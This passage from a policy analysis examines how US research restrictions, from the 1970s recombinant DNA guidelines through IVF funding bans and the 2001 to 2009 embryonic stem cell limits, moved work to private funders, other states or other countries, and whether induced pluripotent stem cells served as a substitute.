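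By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria that made rat insulin and wanted to repeat the experiment with the human gene. Biogen, a new biotechnology company, paid for four of them to spend a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England with the necessary containment. After much work there, they discovered that their starting material was contaminated, and they had no time to start again. Ullrich went to a facility in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly and also failed, partly because samples were contaminated on the journey. In August 1978 the Genentech and City of Hope team made human insulin in bacteria.

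Gilbert's trip is a clear case of relocation. His group had a working method and a laboratory at Harvard, and went to England because it could not get into a suitable laboratory at home. But Porton Down offered the containment that the American rules demanded, and far more than Gilbert's own laboratory had. If the hazard was real, the move reduced it, and r was below 1. Ullrich's trip had the opposite effect, since Stern describes the French containment rules as slightly more lax. Little work moved in either case.

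The guidelines may have changed who won. Stern thinks Gilbert's group might have roughly caught up with Genentech if the month in England had gone well, though it would still have been further from a product a company could sell. Ullrich would have been too late in any case. Harvard also had other problems. Gilbert first asked a graduate student to get bacteria to produce the protein, but the student's approach did not work, and Gilbert did not bring in a more experienced researcher as a replacement until the end of 1977.

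### Why the City of Hope team chose synthesis

Judging by the chronology, Genentech's partners probably did not build an artificial gene to get around the rules. Riggs (2006), in *City of Hope's Contribution to Early Genentech Research*, traces the idea of combining synthetic DNA with gene splicing to a meeting in late 1974 or early 1975. Gilbert, who had described an enzyme in a seminar, confirmed at the meeting that it could join the pieces. By the summer of 1975, a year before NIH issued its guidelines, Riggs and the chemist Keiichi Itakura were looking for a hormone to make.

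They began with somatostatin, a hormone that has only 14 amino acids and that a sensitive test could detect in tiny amounts. Synthesis had a technical advantage because they could write the gene with the codons that bacteria use most often, rather than rely on bacteria to read a human gene correctly. Itakura had also spent years making DNA chemically and had cut the time it took from years to weeks. The university groups had scientific reasons for their choice too, since a copy of the natural gene could help them study how cells control genes, which an artificial one could not.

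Itakura (2006), in *DNA Synthesis at City of Hope for Genentech*, said that the controversy over recombinant DNA was not a major issue in carrying out the experiments. He mentioned another advantage of synthesis, which is that it avoids the interruptions in human genes that bacteria cannot remove. This cannot have influenced the plan in 1975, because biologists discovered the interruptions only in 1977. Gilbert's method also avoided them, because it copied the gene from messenger RNA, which no longer contains them.

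Riggs and Itakura were speaking thirty years later, with a lawyer present because City of Hope and Genentech were in litigation, and both had an interest in presenting the plan as their own invention. But they had also described it in a grant application to NIH. They agreed to work with Genentech in the spring of 1976, before reviewers rejected the application on the grounds that nobody could do the work in three years. Genentech's money therefore took the place of a federal grant, but not because of an ethical restriction.

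The plan came after Asilomar and the interim rules, so those rules could have influenced it. But the team probably chose synthesis for technical reasons and then benefited from a rule that delayed its rivals. If so, the guidelines moved very little work into synthesis, even though the team using synthesis finished first.

The controversy did affect one part of the design. The team had planned for bacteria to produce somatostatin in its finished form. After a technical problem, Riggs realised that the bacteria could make it with an extra piece of protein attached, which would keep the hormone inactive until chemists cut the piece off in a test tube. Riggs partly credits the public debate for that change. If he is right, public pressure helped make the experiment safer even though the rules did not apply to it.

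Genentech also accepted the rules where they applied. Yansura recalled that its scientists had to use a P4 facility for a vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, but agreed that the guidelines had little effect on the company overall. A ten-litre limit on batches of bacteria made no difference to a research laboratory, which worked with much smaller amounts. Lilly, which was preparing to manufacture the insulin, had to deal with the limit.

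### Gene transfer in Israel and Italy

The other breach on Cook-Deegan's list was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The university's ethics committee had found the proposal very difficult to review, which suggests but does not prove that Cline went abroad to avoid the committee.

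Unlike a private company, Cline was still bound by federal rules when he worked abroad. The recombinant DNA guidelines covered molecules made with federal money, wherever scientists used them. The rules on human subjects covered research by anyone at an institution that had signed an agreement with the government, including privately funded work in another country. Cline resigned as department head, lost several grants and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. A funder's rules can therefore constrain scientists working abroad, provided they still want its money when they return.

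### IVF and the missing ethics board

Research on IVF, the fertilisation of eggs outside the body, raised a different objection, that scientists might damage or discard human embryos. From 1975, regulations barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, NIH's parent department, from funding IVF research unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. In May 1978 the board agreed to consider a proposal that had already passed scientific review. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England that July, which led the department to ask the board about the ethics of IVF in general. A year later the board concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable and that the government could fund it.

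The department never acted on the report. It closed the board in 1980, after the board's budget had gone to a new presidential commission on bioethics. The regulation remained, so anyone who wanted a federal grant for IVF research needed a review by a board that no longer existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* reports that the government never funded an experiment on human embryos through this procedure. Cook-Deegan considers the result a ban, though people often called it a moratorium. The restriction lasted until Congress removed the review requirement in 1993.

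IVF treatment spread without federal grants. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, and by 1995 about 280 clinics were reporting their success rates to the government under a 1992 law. The law gave patients information about how often treatment worked but did not regulate research. Clinics funded research with patients' fees and donations. Those that took no federal money for research on human subjects were also not covered by the federal rules on consent and ethical review.

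### What the Dickey-Wicker amendment forbids

After Congress allowed funding, NIH asked a panel to recommend what it should support. In September 1994 the panel endorsed several kinds of embryo research, including, under limited conditions, creating embryos for research. NIH's advisory committee accepted the report on 2 December, and within hours President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos. NIH continued preparing guidelines for research on embryos left over from fertility treatment until Congress stopped that work.

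It did so on 26 January 1996 with a clause in a spending law, which people call the Dickey-Wicker amendment after the two congressmen behind it. Congress has renewed it every year since. It bars the health department, and therefore NIH, from spending its funds on:

- creating human embryos for research purposes; or
- research in which human embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly put at greater risk of injury or death than federal rules allow for foetuses in the womb.

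The original text defined an embryo as any organism, not already protected as a human research subject, that comes from one or more human eggs or sperm by fertilisation, parthenogenesis (the development of an egg without fertilisation), cloning or any other means. According to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, Congress soon widened the definition to cover embryos derived from ordinary body cells, presumably because scientists had announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

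The amendment does not make any experiment illegal, and a company, charity or state government can pay for everything on the list. It also does not clearly cover research on cells that someone else has already taken from an embryo, a gap that the 2001 stem cell policy relied on.

Cook-Deegan points out that Congress knew the research would continue with private money. If legislators mainly wanted to keep taxpayers from supporting work that many of them thought wrong, the shift to private funding did not defeat the rule. The shift matters much more if legislators wanted fewer embryos destroyed, because any embryo that was destroyed in a private laboratory but would have survived without the rule counts against it.

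### Whether federal money would have brought oversight

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the refusal to fund IVF research had removed the government's most direct way of preventing unacceptable practices. American research ethics rules are usually conditions of a grant, such as the requirement that a committee review an institution's experiments on people. When the government offers no grants, it cannot set these conditions. A House committee complained in 1993 that the field had come to rely on a private sector without regulation or clear guidelines. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could not even monitor the work.

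But the clinics mostly provided treatment, which infertile couples would have paid for even if universities had received research grants. Private clinics also came first in Britain. The Medical Research Council refused in 1971 to support Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, whose work led to Louise Brown's birth, and they opened a private clinic in 1980. American clinics that would have opened anyway do not belong in the displacement share. Clinics funded by fees could also have turned down federal grants to avoid the conditions attached to them.

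The argument is stronger for research than for treatment. Cook-Deegan found that the ban had moved IVF research to private centres and left most of it outside the scientific mainstream. We have no good figures for how much research moved and how much stopped, so s is unknown. It is also unclear whether the displaced experiments did more harm than federally funded ones would have, since both could destroy embryos. Some of the research that never took place might have made treatment safer, in which case stopping it did harm.

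The ban may also have reduced the government's influence over clinics that would never have applied for a grant. Companies voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were available to them because NIH funded the field and had written detailed rules for it. If NIH had funded IVF research in the 1980s, it would have needed rules for that too, and some private clinics might have adopted them. But the clinics would have had less reason to do so than the companies did. In 1977 most people expected Congress to legislate on recombinant DNA, and scientists could hope to show by experiment that the work was safe, whereas no experiment could settle the moral status of an embryo.

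Britain regulated the work directly. Under an Act of 1990, an independent authority licenses IVF clinics and research on human embryos, whether the money is public or private. Parliament set the outer limits, including a ban on growing embryos for more than 14 days, and the authority decides individual cases within them. Congress could have passed a similar law while still refusing to fund embryo research, so the lack of oversight in the United States had as much to do with the absence of such a law as with the funding ban. But the British authority began licensing only in 1991, thirteen years after Louise Brown's birth, and for the last six of those years clinics had only a voluntary scheme.

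A licensing law can also move work abroad. Cook-Deegan describes a British woman who wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her husband while he was in a coma. The law required his written consent, which he had been unable to give. The solution was for her to take the sperm to another European Union country for treatment.

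## Where embryonic stem cell research went under United States funding limits, 2001 to 2009

In November 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), which come from an embryo a few days old and can become almost any type of cell. Extracting them destroys the embryo. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and scientists can share the resulting population, called a cell line, for years. The Dickey-Wicker amendment barred federal funding for this work, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for it.

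In January 1999 the health department's lawyer decided that the government could still fund research on cells that someone else had extracted, because the cells were not embryos. NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and invited applications, but the new Bush administration paused the reviews of those applications in April 2001, before NIH had made any grants.

### The policy of 9 August 2001

President George W. Bush chose a compromise that let scientists spend federal money on hESC lines that already existed. NIH (2001) explained that the process of deriving a line from an embryo had to have begun before 9 p.m. Eastern time on 9 August. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without financial inducement.

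Federal money could not pay for deriving stem cell lines from newly destroyed embryos, research on those lines, creating embryos for research or cloning embryos. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) shows that the decision covered only federal funds. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for all of this work, except where a state banned it, as Louisiana did.

The White House expected more than 60 stem cell lines to be available. NIH eventually listed 78, but 16 failed to grow into usable lines, according to the health department's 2004 *Fact Sheet*, and others were unavailable or unsuitable. Scientists with federal grants eventually had 21 to choose from. The Congressional Research Service reports that these were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer lines.

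Whether the policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. It provided the first federal money for hESC research, about $24 million in 2005. But the guidelines of August 2000 would also have let scientists use federal grants to study new lines created with private money. Most studies of the policy treat it as a restriction because scientists had expected those guidelines to take effect.

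Scientists who wanted to use newer stem cell lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything the government funded, which often meant building a second laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that raising the money and setting up the laboratory took resources from other projects, so he was limiting his effort in the field. Some of his work apparently stopped rather than moving elsewhere.

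### The shortfall after 2001

Furman and colleagues estimated how much the policy reduced US research. They took 16 core hESC papers from a report that NIH prepared for the administration in June 2001, and counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007. They classed each citing paper as American or foreign by the corresponding author's address.

Furman and colleagues compared the hESC papers with 51 core papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. RNAi was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but no government restricted it. Its techniques are so different that hESC scientists could not easily switch to it. They measured how far American citations of the hESC papers fell behind foreign ones, then adjusted for any similar change in RNAi, because other countries were gaining on the United States in many fields at the time.

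They concluded that US hESC research ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the policy. The gap was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002–03 and 29 percent in 2004–07. By 2007 it was about 21 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. American hESC research still grew throughout, but less than expected. The number of US papers citing the core work rose from 442 in the years up to 2001 to 1,604 in 2002–07.

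The timing of the fall raises some doubt about its cause. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced in August 2001 could have affected few of that year's papers. They suggest that the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists, but its result was settled only in December, which also leaves little time. American hESC output was also 36 percent below the expected level in 1999, before the election, and largely recovered in 2000. There were so few papers in the early years that such swings may be noise.

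The fall in 2002 and 2003 is more convincing because it also appears with other comparison groups. It was 46 percent relative to papers that had appeared next to the hESC papers in the same journals, and 36 percent relative to research on animal and adult stem cells. Switching from hESCs to animal or adult cells would have raised US output in that comparison field and inflated the 36 percent figure, yet it was the smallest of the three. Some researchers may still have switched, but there is no sign in these results that this was common.

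The recovery began at wealthy universities. Output at the top 25 US universities averaged 33 percent below the expected level, compared with 46 percent at other US institutions. The top 25 recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept their hESC work apart from federally funded research. Furman and colleagues think private funding for hESC research roughly matched public funding in these years, although precise figures are hard to find.

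International co-authorship also helped. Papers that American scientists wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers with only American authors fared worse. State funding came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants in December 2005, after the gap had been narrowing for more than a year.

### The US share over the whole decade

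In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached the more reassuring conclusion that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US hESC research. They identified 1,847 hESC papers published up to 2010 and recorded the countries where the authors worked. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of these papers, compared with 31 percent of other stem cell papers and 34 percent of RNAi papers.

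They also divided other countries by policy. The ten "constrained" countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had laws or strong cultural norms against much of the work. The 34 "flexible" countries included Britain, Israel, China and Singapore.

| Share of papers | hESC, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
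| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

(The 31 percent for other American stem cell work covers the longer period from 1980.)

Constrained countries' share of hESC research was less than half their share of research in the other two fields. Germany allowed scientists to study existing lines but not to derive new ones. This resembled Bush's policy, except that German law also applied to private money. Germany's share of research was 4 percent for hESCs and 8 percent for other stem cells. This difference suggests that rules covering all funding reduce research more than limits on one funder, although national attitudes may explain part of it.

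The shares in the table add up to about 100 percent, so when one group of countries publishes less, the share of the others rises even if they publish nothing extra. The table alone therefore can't show that work moved from constrained countries to flexible ones. If the constrained countries are excluded, flexible countries account for about 61 percent of the remaining hESC papers and 60 percent of the remaining papers on other stem cells, so this comparison shows no sign of relocation. The equivalent figure for RNAi is 52 percent, so a comparison with RNAi allows for some relocation.

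Between 2002 and 2010, American hESC scientists worked with co-authors in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with co-authors in constrained ones. In other stem cell research and RNAi, the ratio was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues suggest that working with foreign partners was a hedge against restrictions at home. However, flexible countries produced nearly five times as many hESC papers as constrained countries, and only about one and a half times as many in the other fields. The collaboration ratios may simply reflect where potential co-authors worked.

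### Deriving new cell lines

*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separates papers on deriving new cell lines from papers on how the cells specialise and on medical uses, because an overall count could hide a large effect on the work that the policy most discouraged. Only 94 of its 993 human embryonic stem cell papers were on derivation.

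The US share of derivation research fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–05, then rose to 27.3 percent in 2006–08. Over the same three periods, its share of research on specialisation rose from 25 percent to 31.6 percent and then to 33 percent. Moon and Cho conclude that the policy delayed American derivation research while scientists made progress on topics they could study with the approved lines.

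This is plausible, but the three American shares for derivation rest on only 2, 5 and 30 papers. If the United States had kept its 25 percent share in 2002–05, it would have had 9 papers, just four more than it did. The method of sorting papers was also loose, since the search terms for derivation included "in vitro fertilization".

Moon and Cho attribute the recovery partly to international collaboration. Of the 37 American derivation papers, 26 (70 percent) had foreign co-authors, compared with 23 percent of RNAi papers. But American hESC scientists were already collaborating heavily before the policy. Ten of their 14 papers from 1998–2001 had foreign co-authors, and the rate fell to about 40 percent afterwards. In a new field with only a few expert laboratories, scientists may have needed foreign partners whatever the government funded.

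The policy's effect on derivation was also indirect. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment would have barred federal funding for derivation even under the August 2000 guidelines. The 2001 policy made new lines less useful, because no laboratory could study them with a federal grant. Moving a derivation project to Britain or Israel did not avoid this restriction, since the cutoff date applied to foreign lines as well.

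### Why the estimates differ

Scientists published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after Thomson's announcement, equal to about 2 percent of the 1,847 that Vakili and colleagues counted. If the policy prevented 20 American papers in those years, adding them back would raise the US share for the whole period from 34 to less than 35 percent. The US could therefore have had a severe but short setback in the early 2000s and still had a normal share over the decade.

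The studies also define hESC research differently. A paper can cite Thomson's work without using human embryonic cells, and a laboratory can use the cells without citing any of the 16 core papers. According to Moon and Cho, Peter Löser and colleagues had earlier suggested that this difference explains much of the disagreement. US performance seems to decline when researchers count papers that cite Thomson, but not when they count papers that report deriving or using hESC lines. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) again found that the American contribution had stayed high.

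Furman and colleagues compared changes over time, while the main result of Vakili and colleagues compares the size of the US share across fields. The second comparison assumes that without the policy the United States would have had about the same share in each field. If it would have had a larger share of hESC research, a share of 34 percent could still be a loss. Comparing changes over time is also a problem, because there was so little hESC research before 2001. In Moon and Cho's data, the US share of hESC papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–08, while its share of RNAi papers fell from 47 to 34 percent. Taken at face value, this would mean that the policy helped US hESC research.

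The policy probably set American research back for two or three years, mainly at institutions that could not easily raise private money, but had little effect on its total output by 2010. The size of the setback is far too uncertain to state as precisely as 35 to 40 percent.

### How much moved

A paper that an American laboratory produced with private money counts as US output, so the shortfall is the number of papers still missing after some of the work had found other funding. The shortfall alone therefore doesn't determine the displacement share, s. Suppose the policy kept 100 papers from getting federal funding and private money paid for 60 of them. The shortfall would be 40 papers and s would be 0.6. If the policy had instead affected 50 papers and private money had paid for 10, the shortfall would still be 40, but s would be 0.2.

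Relocation could also have inflated the estimated decline, because Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to foreign output. If the United States and other countries would each have produced 100 papers, but 20 of the American papers moved abroad, American output would fall by a fifth, to 80, while its ratio to foreign output would fall by a third, to 80/120.

The evidence of relocation is mostly anecdotal. More than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to President Bush in April 2004 that researchers had already moved to countries such as Britain. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. If those countries invested more as a result, the extra research counts as relocated work, but nobody has counted the papers.

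U.S. states certainly provided a large amount of substitute funding. In November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years and set up an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to distribute it. By 2007 the states together were providing about $250 million a year for hESC research, according to Vakili and colleagues, while NIH spent $88 million in 2008. Furman and colleagues caution that only a limited part of the approved state money had become research grants by 2007.

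Publication trends were similar across the states until about 2007. After that, output rose sharply in the five states that had begun funding hESC research in 2005–06 and declined in states that never funded it. California eventually accounted for 30 percent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts for 12 percent. Some of that concentration reflects existing strengths. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* tries to account for this by comparing California with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it. It estimates that California produced 20 percent more stem cell papers than it would have without its funding programme, with little change in their average quality.

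California's voters were responding to the federal limits, so much of this money might not have existed without those limits. If the states paid for more research than the policy had stopped, s would be above 1. That may have happened in the later years, especially because California had committed its money for a decade and the federal limits lasted less than eight years. But the California estimate covers all stem cell research, so it does not measure how much of the extra work used embryonic cells.

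### Oversight without federal money

In its 2005 guidelines, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described a "patchwork" of rules on privately funded hESC research, which many people wrongly assumed was unregulated. Depending on the project, scientists might have to follow rules on human subjects or laboratory animals, state laws, the terms of patent licences and the policies of their own institution. The Food and Drug Administration regulated any work intended to produce a treatment. But few of these rules were written for hESCs, and research without a federal grant could lack some standard protections.

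The committee proposed voluntary guidelines for all hESC research, whoever paid for it. Each institution would set up an oversight committee that included scientists, experts in law and ethics, and members of the public. Work in a dish with existing anonymous lines would generally need only notification and proof of where the cells came from. Scientists would need the oversight committee's approval to derive a new line or put human cells into animals. They could not grow a human embryo for more than 14 days or breed animals that had received hESCs. Donors would have to give informed consent and could not receive payment.

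California made similar rules binding on the scientists it funded. It temporarily adopted the National Academies' guidelines in 2005 and replaced them with its own regulations in November 2006. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) describes several protections for women who donated eggs. Researchers had to check that donors understood the research, and institutions had to ensure free treatment for medical complications. The doctor who collected the eggs could not lead the study or profit from it. Hall had been interim president of the state's stem cell agency, so the paper is not an independent assessment, but the rules as written went well beyond Bush's three conditions for donation.

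So research that moved from federal to Californian money probably received more ethical scrutiny, and research that moved to Britain needed a licence from a national authority. Oversight was weaker elsewhere. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, published in 2021, notes that the United States still had no federal requirement for institutions to oversee human embryo research, and that China and India had no national authority to oversee it. A privately funded American laboratory could ignore the National Academies' guidelines, although some institutions adopted their approach. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* reports that Oregon Health & Science University based its 2008 policy on the guidelines. That policy allowed scientists to create embryos for research, subject to review.

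Opponents of the research saw the destruction of embryos as the main harm, and better oversight did not address it. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Research Standards Offered* that the people who wrote the guidelines did not share most Americans' ethical views. If destroying an embryo is the harm, r is 1 for every line derived with private money, however carefully a committee reviews the project. Research that moved to existing lines destroyed no further embryos, so r was close to zero for that work. Supporters replied that clinics would probably discard many of the embryos anyway. In their letter, the House members put the number in frozen storage at about 400,000.

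### The repeal in 2009

President Barack Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009, and NIH issued new guidelines that July. Scientists could now use federal money to study newer lines if the embryos were left over from fertility treatment and the donors had given detailed written consent, and they no longer had to keep separate laboratories for them. Opponents sued, arguing that the Dickey-Wicker amendment prohibited the funding. A court suspended the funding for about two weeks in 2010, but the government won on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. By then 200 lines were eligible.

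The new federal standard was so much stricter that some lines Bush had approved might not meet it. Few laboratories had followed such detailed consent procedures before 2006, so NIH set up a group to review older lines individually. NIH's regular spending on hESC research rose from $88 million in 2008 to $126 million in 2010. Under Dickey-Wicker, deriving a new line still required private or state funding.

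## Induced pluripotent cells and embryo models as substitutes, 1999 to 2026

In 2006 scientists in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 two groups did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) did not require destroying an embryo. Supporters of the 2001 limits on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) soon claimed the discovery as a success for the policy. If they were right, the limits caused unusually benign displacement, because the new method avoided the ethical objection and was also better for some purposes.

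### Reprogramming with four genes

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes. A skin cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it, and proteins called transcription factors control which ones. An embryonic stem cell is pluripotent, meaning it can become almost any type of cell. A skin cell does not return to that state on its own, but the cloning of Dolly the sheep showed that an egg could reset the genes of an adult cell.

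Yamanaka's Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (2012), describes how his group searched for factors that could make ordinary cells pluripotent. The group compared the genes active in mouse embryonic stem cells with those active in other tissues, and by 2004 it had 24 candidates. To test them, it used connective-tissue cells from mice with an added drug-resistance gene that would switch on only if a cell returned to an embryonic state. Kazutoshi Takahashi used viruses to carry the candidate genes into the cells and then applied the drug.

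None of the 24 genes worked alone. Takahashi then tried all of them together, mainly as practice for a larger search, and after four weeks several colonies had survived. Yamanaka suspected contamination and asked him to repeat the experiment repeatedly. By leaving out one gene at a time, Takahashi narrowed the list to four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. The same four worked in human cells the following year. However, c-Myc can cause cancer, and the viruses inserted the genes permanently into the cells' DNA. The group later found ways to avoid both problems.

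### Why Yamanaka looked for a substitute

Yamanaka set the goal when he opened his first laboratory, at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, in December 1999. President Bush announced the American funding policy twenty months later, so Yamanaka cannot have got the idea from it.

A restriction in Japan may have prompted Shinya Yamanaka to look for a substitute for human embryonic stem cells. James Thomson's 1998 paper on these cells had excited him, but he recalled that scientists in Japan were not allowed to use them at the time. He wanted cells that could be made without embryos and that a patient's immune system would not reject after a transplant. He also thought it unwise for his small new group to compete with famous laboratories that were already trying to turn embryonic stem cells into heart and nerve cells, so he decided to work in the opposite direction and turn mature cells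 into stem cells.

Yamanaka's ethical motive seems to have been personal as well as legal. In a 2007 newspaper interview, he described looking at an embryo, seeing little difference between it and his daughters, and deciding that there must be another way. The interview is cited in *Public Comment* (Louttit, 2026), a submission to NIH from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion.

The Japanese restriction may have helped Yamanaka choose reprogramming, but he might well have chosen it anyway. Without the restriction, he would still have had his scruples, the problem of immune rejection and a reason to avoid crowded topics. He continued with reprogramming after Japan began to allow work with hESCs, under strict review, in September 2001. Until 2006 his group worked with mouse cells, which the rules on human embryos did not cover.

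### The claim that American limits deserve the credit

Thomson's group and Yamanaka's reported human iPSCs on the same day in November 2007. Both used Oct4 (another name for Oct3/4) and Sox2, but the other two genes Thomson's group used were Nanog and Lin28. Karl Zinsmeister, Bush's domestic policy adviser, said that the president's limits had helped bring the work about. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, a former member of Bush's bioethics council, wrote that the discovery vindicated Bush.

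This view has some merit. In 2005 the bioethics council published a report on four ways to obtain pluripotent cells without destroying embryos, including reprogramming. In June 2007 Bush ordered NIH to support research of this kind. Louttit argues more generally that ethical limits on research open the way for new technologies.

But the order came ten months after Yamanaka's group had published its mouse results. Thomson is also a poor example of a scientist whom the policy forced to look elsewhere, because his own hESC lines met the cutoff date and he could study them with federal money. He had moral reservations about the research, and Louttit quotes him as saying that anyone who is not at least a little uncomfortable with hESC research has not thought about it enough. Like Yamanaka, he could have wanted an alternative without any rule requiring him to find one.

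In December 2007 Thomson and Alan Leshner, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the discovery had come despite the restrictions and had depended on earlier hESC research. Yamanaka also said his group could never have made human iPSCs without the earlier reports on hESCs. Scientists needed 17 years to get from mouse embryonic stem cells to human ones, but only a year to get from mouse iPSCs to human ones, partly because they already knew how to grow human pluripotent cells and what the cells should look like.

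The American policy may have drawn some money and attention to alternatives, but scientists would probably have discovered iPSCs at about the same time without it. If every country had banned hESC research in 1998, human iPSCs might have taken longer to develop.

### Who used the new cells

A rule can affect how quickly people adopt an invention even if the rule had little to do with the invention. After 2007, scientists who wanted to avoid separate laboratories and uncertain grants had an obvious reason to choose iPSCs.

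*Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) examined 2,086 papers that used human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), human induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), or both. In 2008, 15 papers (5.1 percent) used iPSCs, and 3 of those also used hESCs. In 2010, 161 of 574 papers (28 percent) used iPSCs, and 100 of those (62 percent) also used hESCs.

In 2010, hESCs still appeared in 513 of the 574 papers, or 89 percent. The 2008 percentage implies that about 282 of roughly 294 papers used hESCs that year, so their share fell slightly by 2010 while the number of papers using them rose by about 80 percent. Some of that growth may have come from the looser federal policy of 2009 and from state funding. Scott and colleagues concluded that scientists were using iPSCs alongside hESCs, not as replacements for them, but allowed that this might be a trial period for the new technique.

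Most scientists who used iPSCs were established hESC researchers. In 2008 and 2009, 55 senior scientists published papers using both types of cell, compared with 14 who had used only iPSCs.

Scott and colleagues also surveyed 118 scientists at the 2010 meeting of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Those who worked only with iPSCs said they chose the cells because they were exciting, easy to make and promising for medicine. Very few mentioned funding worries and none mentioned policy restrictions, whereas scientists who used only hESCs worried about both. These answers don't rule out displacement, because scientists who had switched to iPSCs to escape the rules would have had less reason to worry about them.

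The number of iPSC papers grew much faster than the number of hESC papers had after 1998. Scott and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the policies and controversy that hESC scientists faced in the early years. But iPSC scientists could use methods for growing human pluripotent cells developed over the previous decade, so they would have progressed faster under any policy.

### Why iPSCs did not replace hESCs at once

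A laboratory that makes a new line of iPSCs has to check that the cells are pluripotent. Yamanaka's group used a demanding test for mouse cells. They injected iPSCs into mouse embryos, let the embryos grow into adult mice, and found that the mice could pass the cells' genes on to their pups. Nobody could ethically do this with human cells, so scientists compared human iPSCs with hESCs, which come from embryos.

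One scientist at the 2010 meeting said that H9, one of Thomson's original lines, was the standard and was necessary as a control. Another said that every iPSC paper they had seen compared the cells to hESCs. By then researchers had also begun to find differences between the two types, which gave them another reason to study both.

Scott and colleagues warned that cutting off federal money for hESC research would also have disastrous consequences for iPSC research. That fear was reasonable in 2011, because a restriction strict enough to stop scientists from using existing hESC lines could have delayed the substitute that the restriction's supporters wanted.

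But existing lines such as H9 can serve as the standard without the destruction of more embryos, so anyone who objects to hESC research on that ground should care more about the number of new lines than about the number of papers. (People who think it wrong to benefit from a past act of destruction will count the papers too.)

### The balance since 2011

Guhr, Kobold and colleagues (2018) found in *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that papers using only induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) had overtaken papers using human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) by 2015 and then increased rapidly. Research on hESCs also grew slightly, but scientists were deriving new lines, which destroys embryos, less often, and most studies still relied on a few early lines. iPSCs therefore seem to have added far more research than they replaced.

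FASEB, a coalition of 20 American scientific societies, opposes new restrictions, but its *Response to Request for Information on Reducing Reliance on Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (2026) attributes the past decade's shift to iPSCs partly to federal limits on hESC lines. It gives no figures. The shift came mostly after 2009, when the limits were looser, and iPSCs had a practical advantage that would have attracted scientists anyway. A laboratory can make them from the blood of a patient with a particular disease and then study that patient's heart or brain cells in a dish.

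Clinical trials are more evenly split between hESCs and iPSCs than laboratory research is. *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial* (2025) lists 116 trials approved by December 2024, in which more than 1,200 patients had received treatments made from hESCs or iPSCs. According to *Elimination of tumorigenic pluripotent stem cells from their differentiated cell therapy products*, about half of ongoing trials still used hESCs, but nearly twice as many iPSC trials as hESC trials had begun in the previous five years. Trials probably lag behind laboratory research in adopting iPSCs because a company has to choose its cell line years before it treats anyone.

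Avoiding immune rejection has proved harder. Making cells for each patient is slow and expensive, so Yamanaka proposed a bank of iPSCs from 140 chosen donors, which he estimated would match up to 90 percent of the Japanese population. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* lists five Parkinson's trials. Three used hESCs and one, in Kyoto, used iPSCs from donors, and all four gave patients drugs to suppress the immune system. The fifth, in the United States, used each patient's own cells without these drugs.

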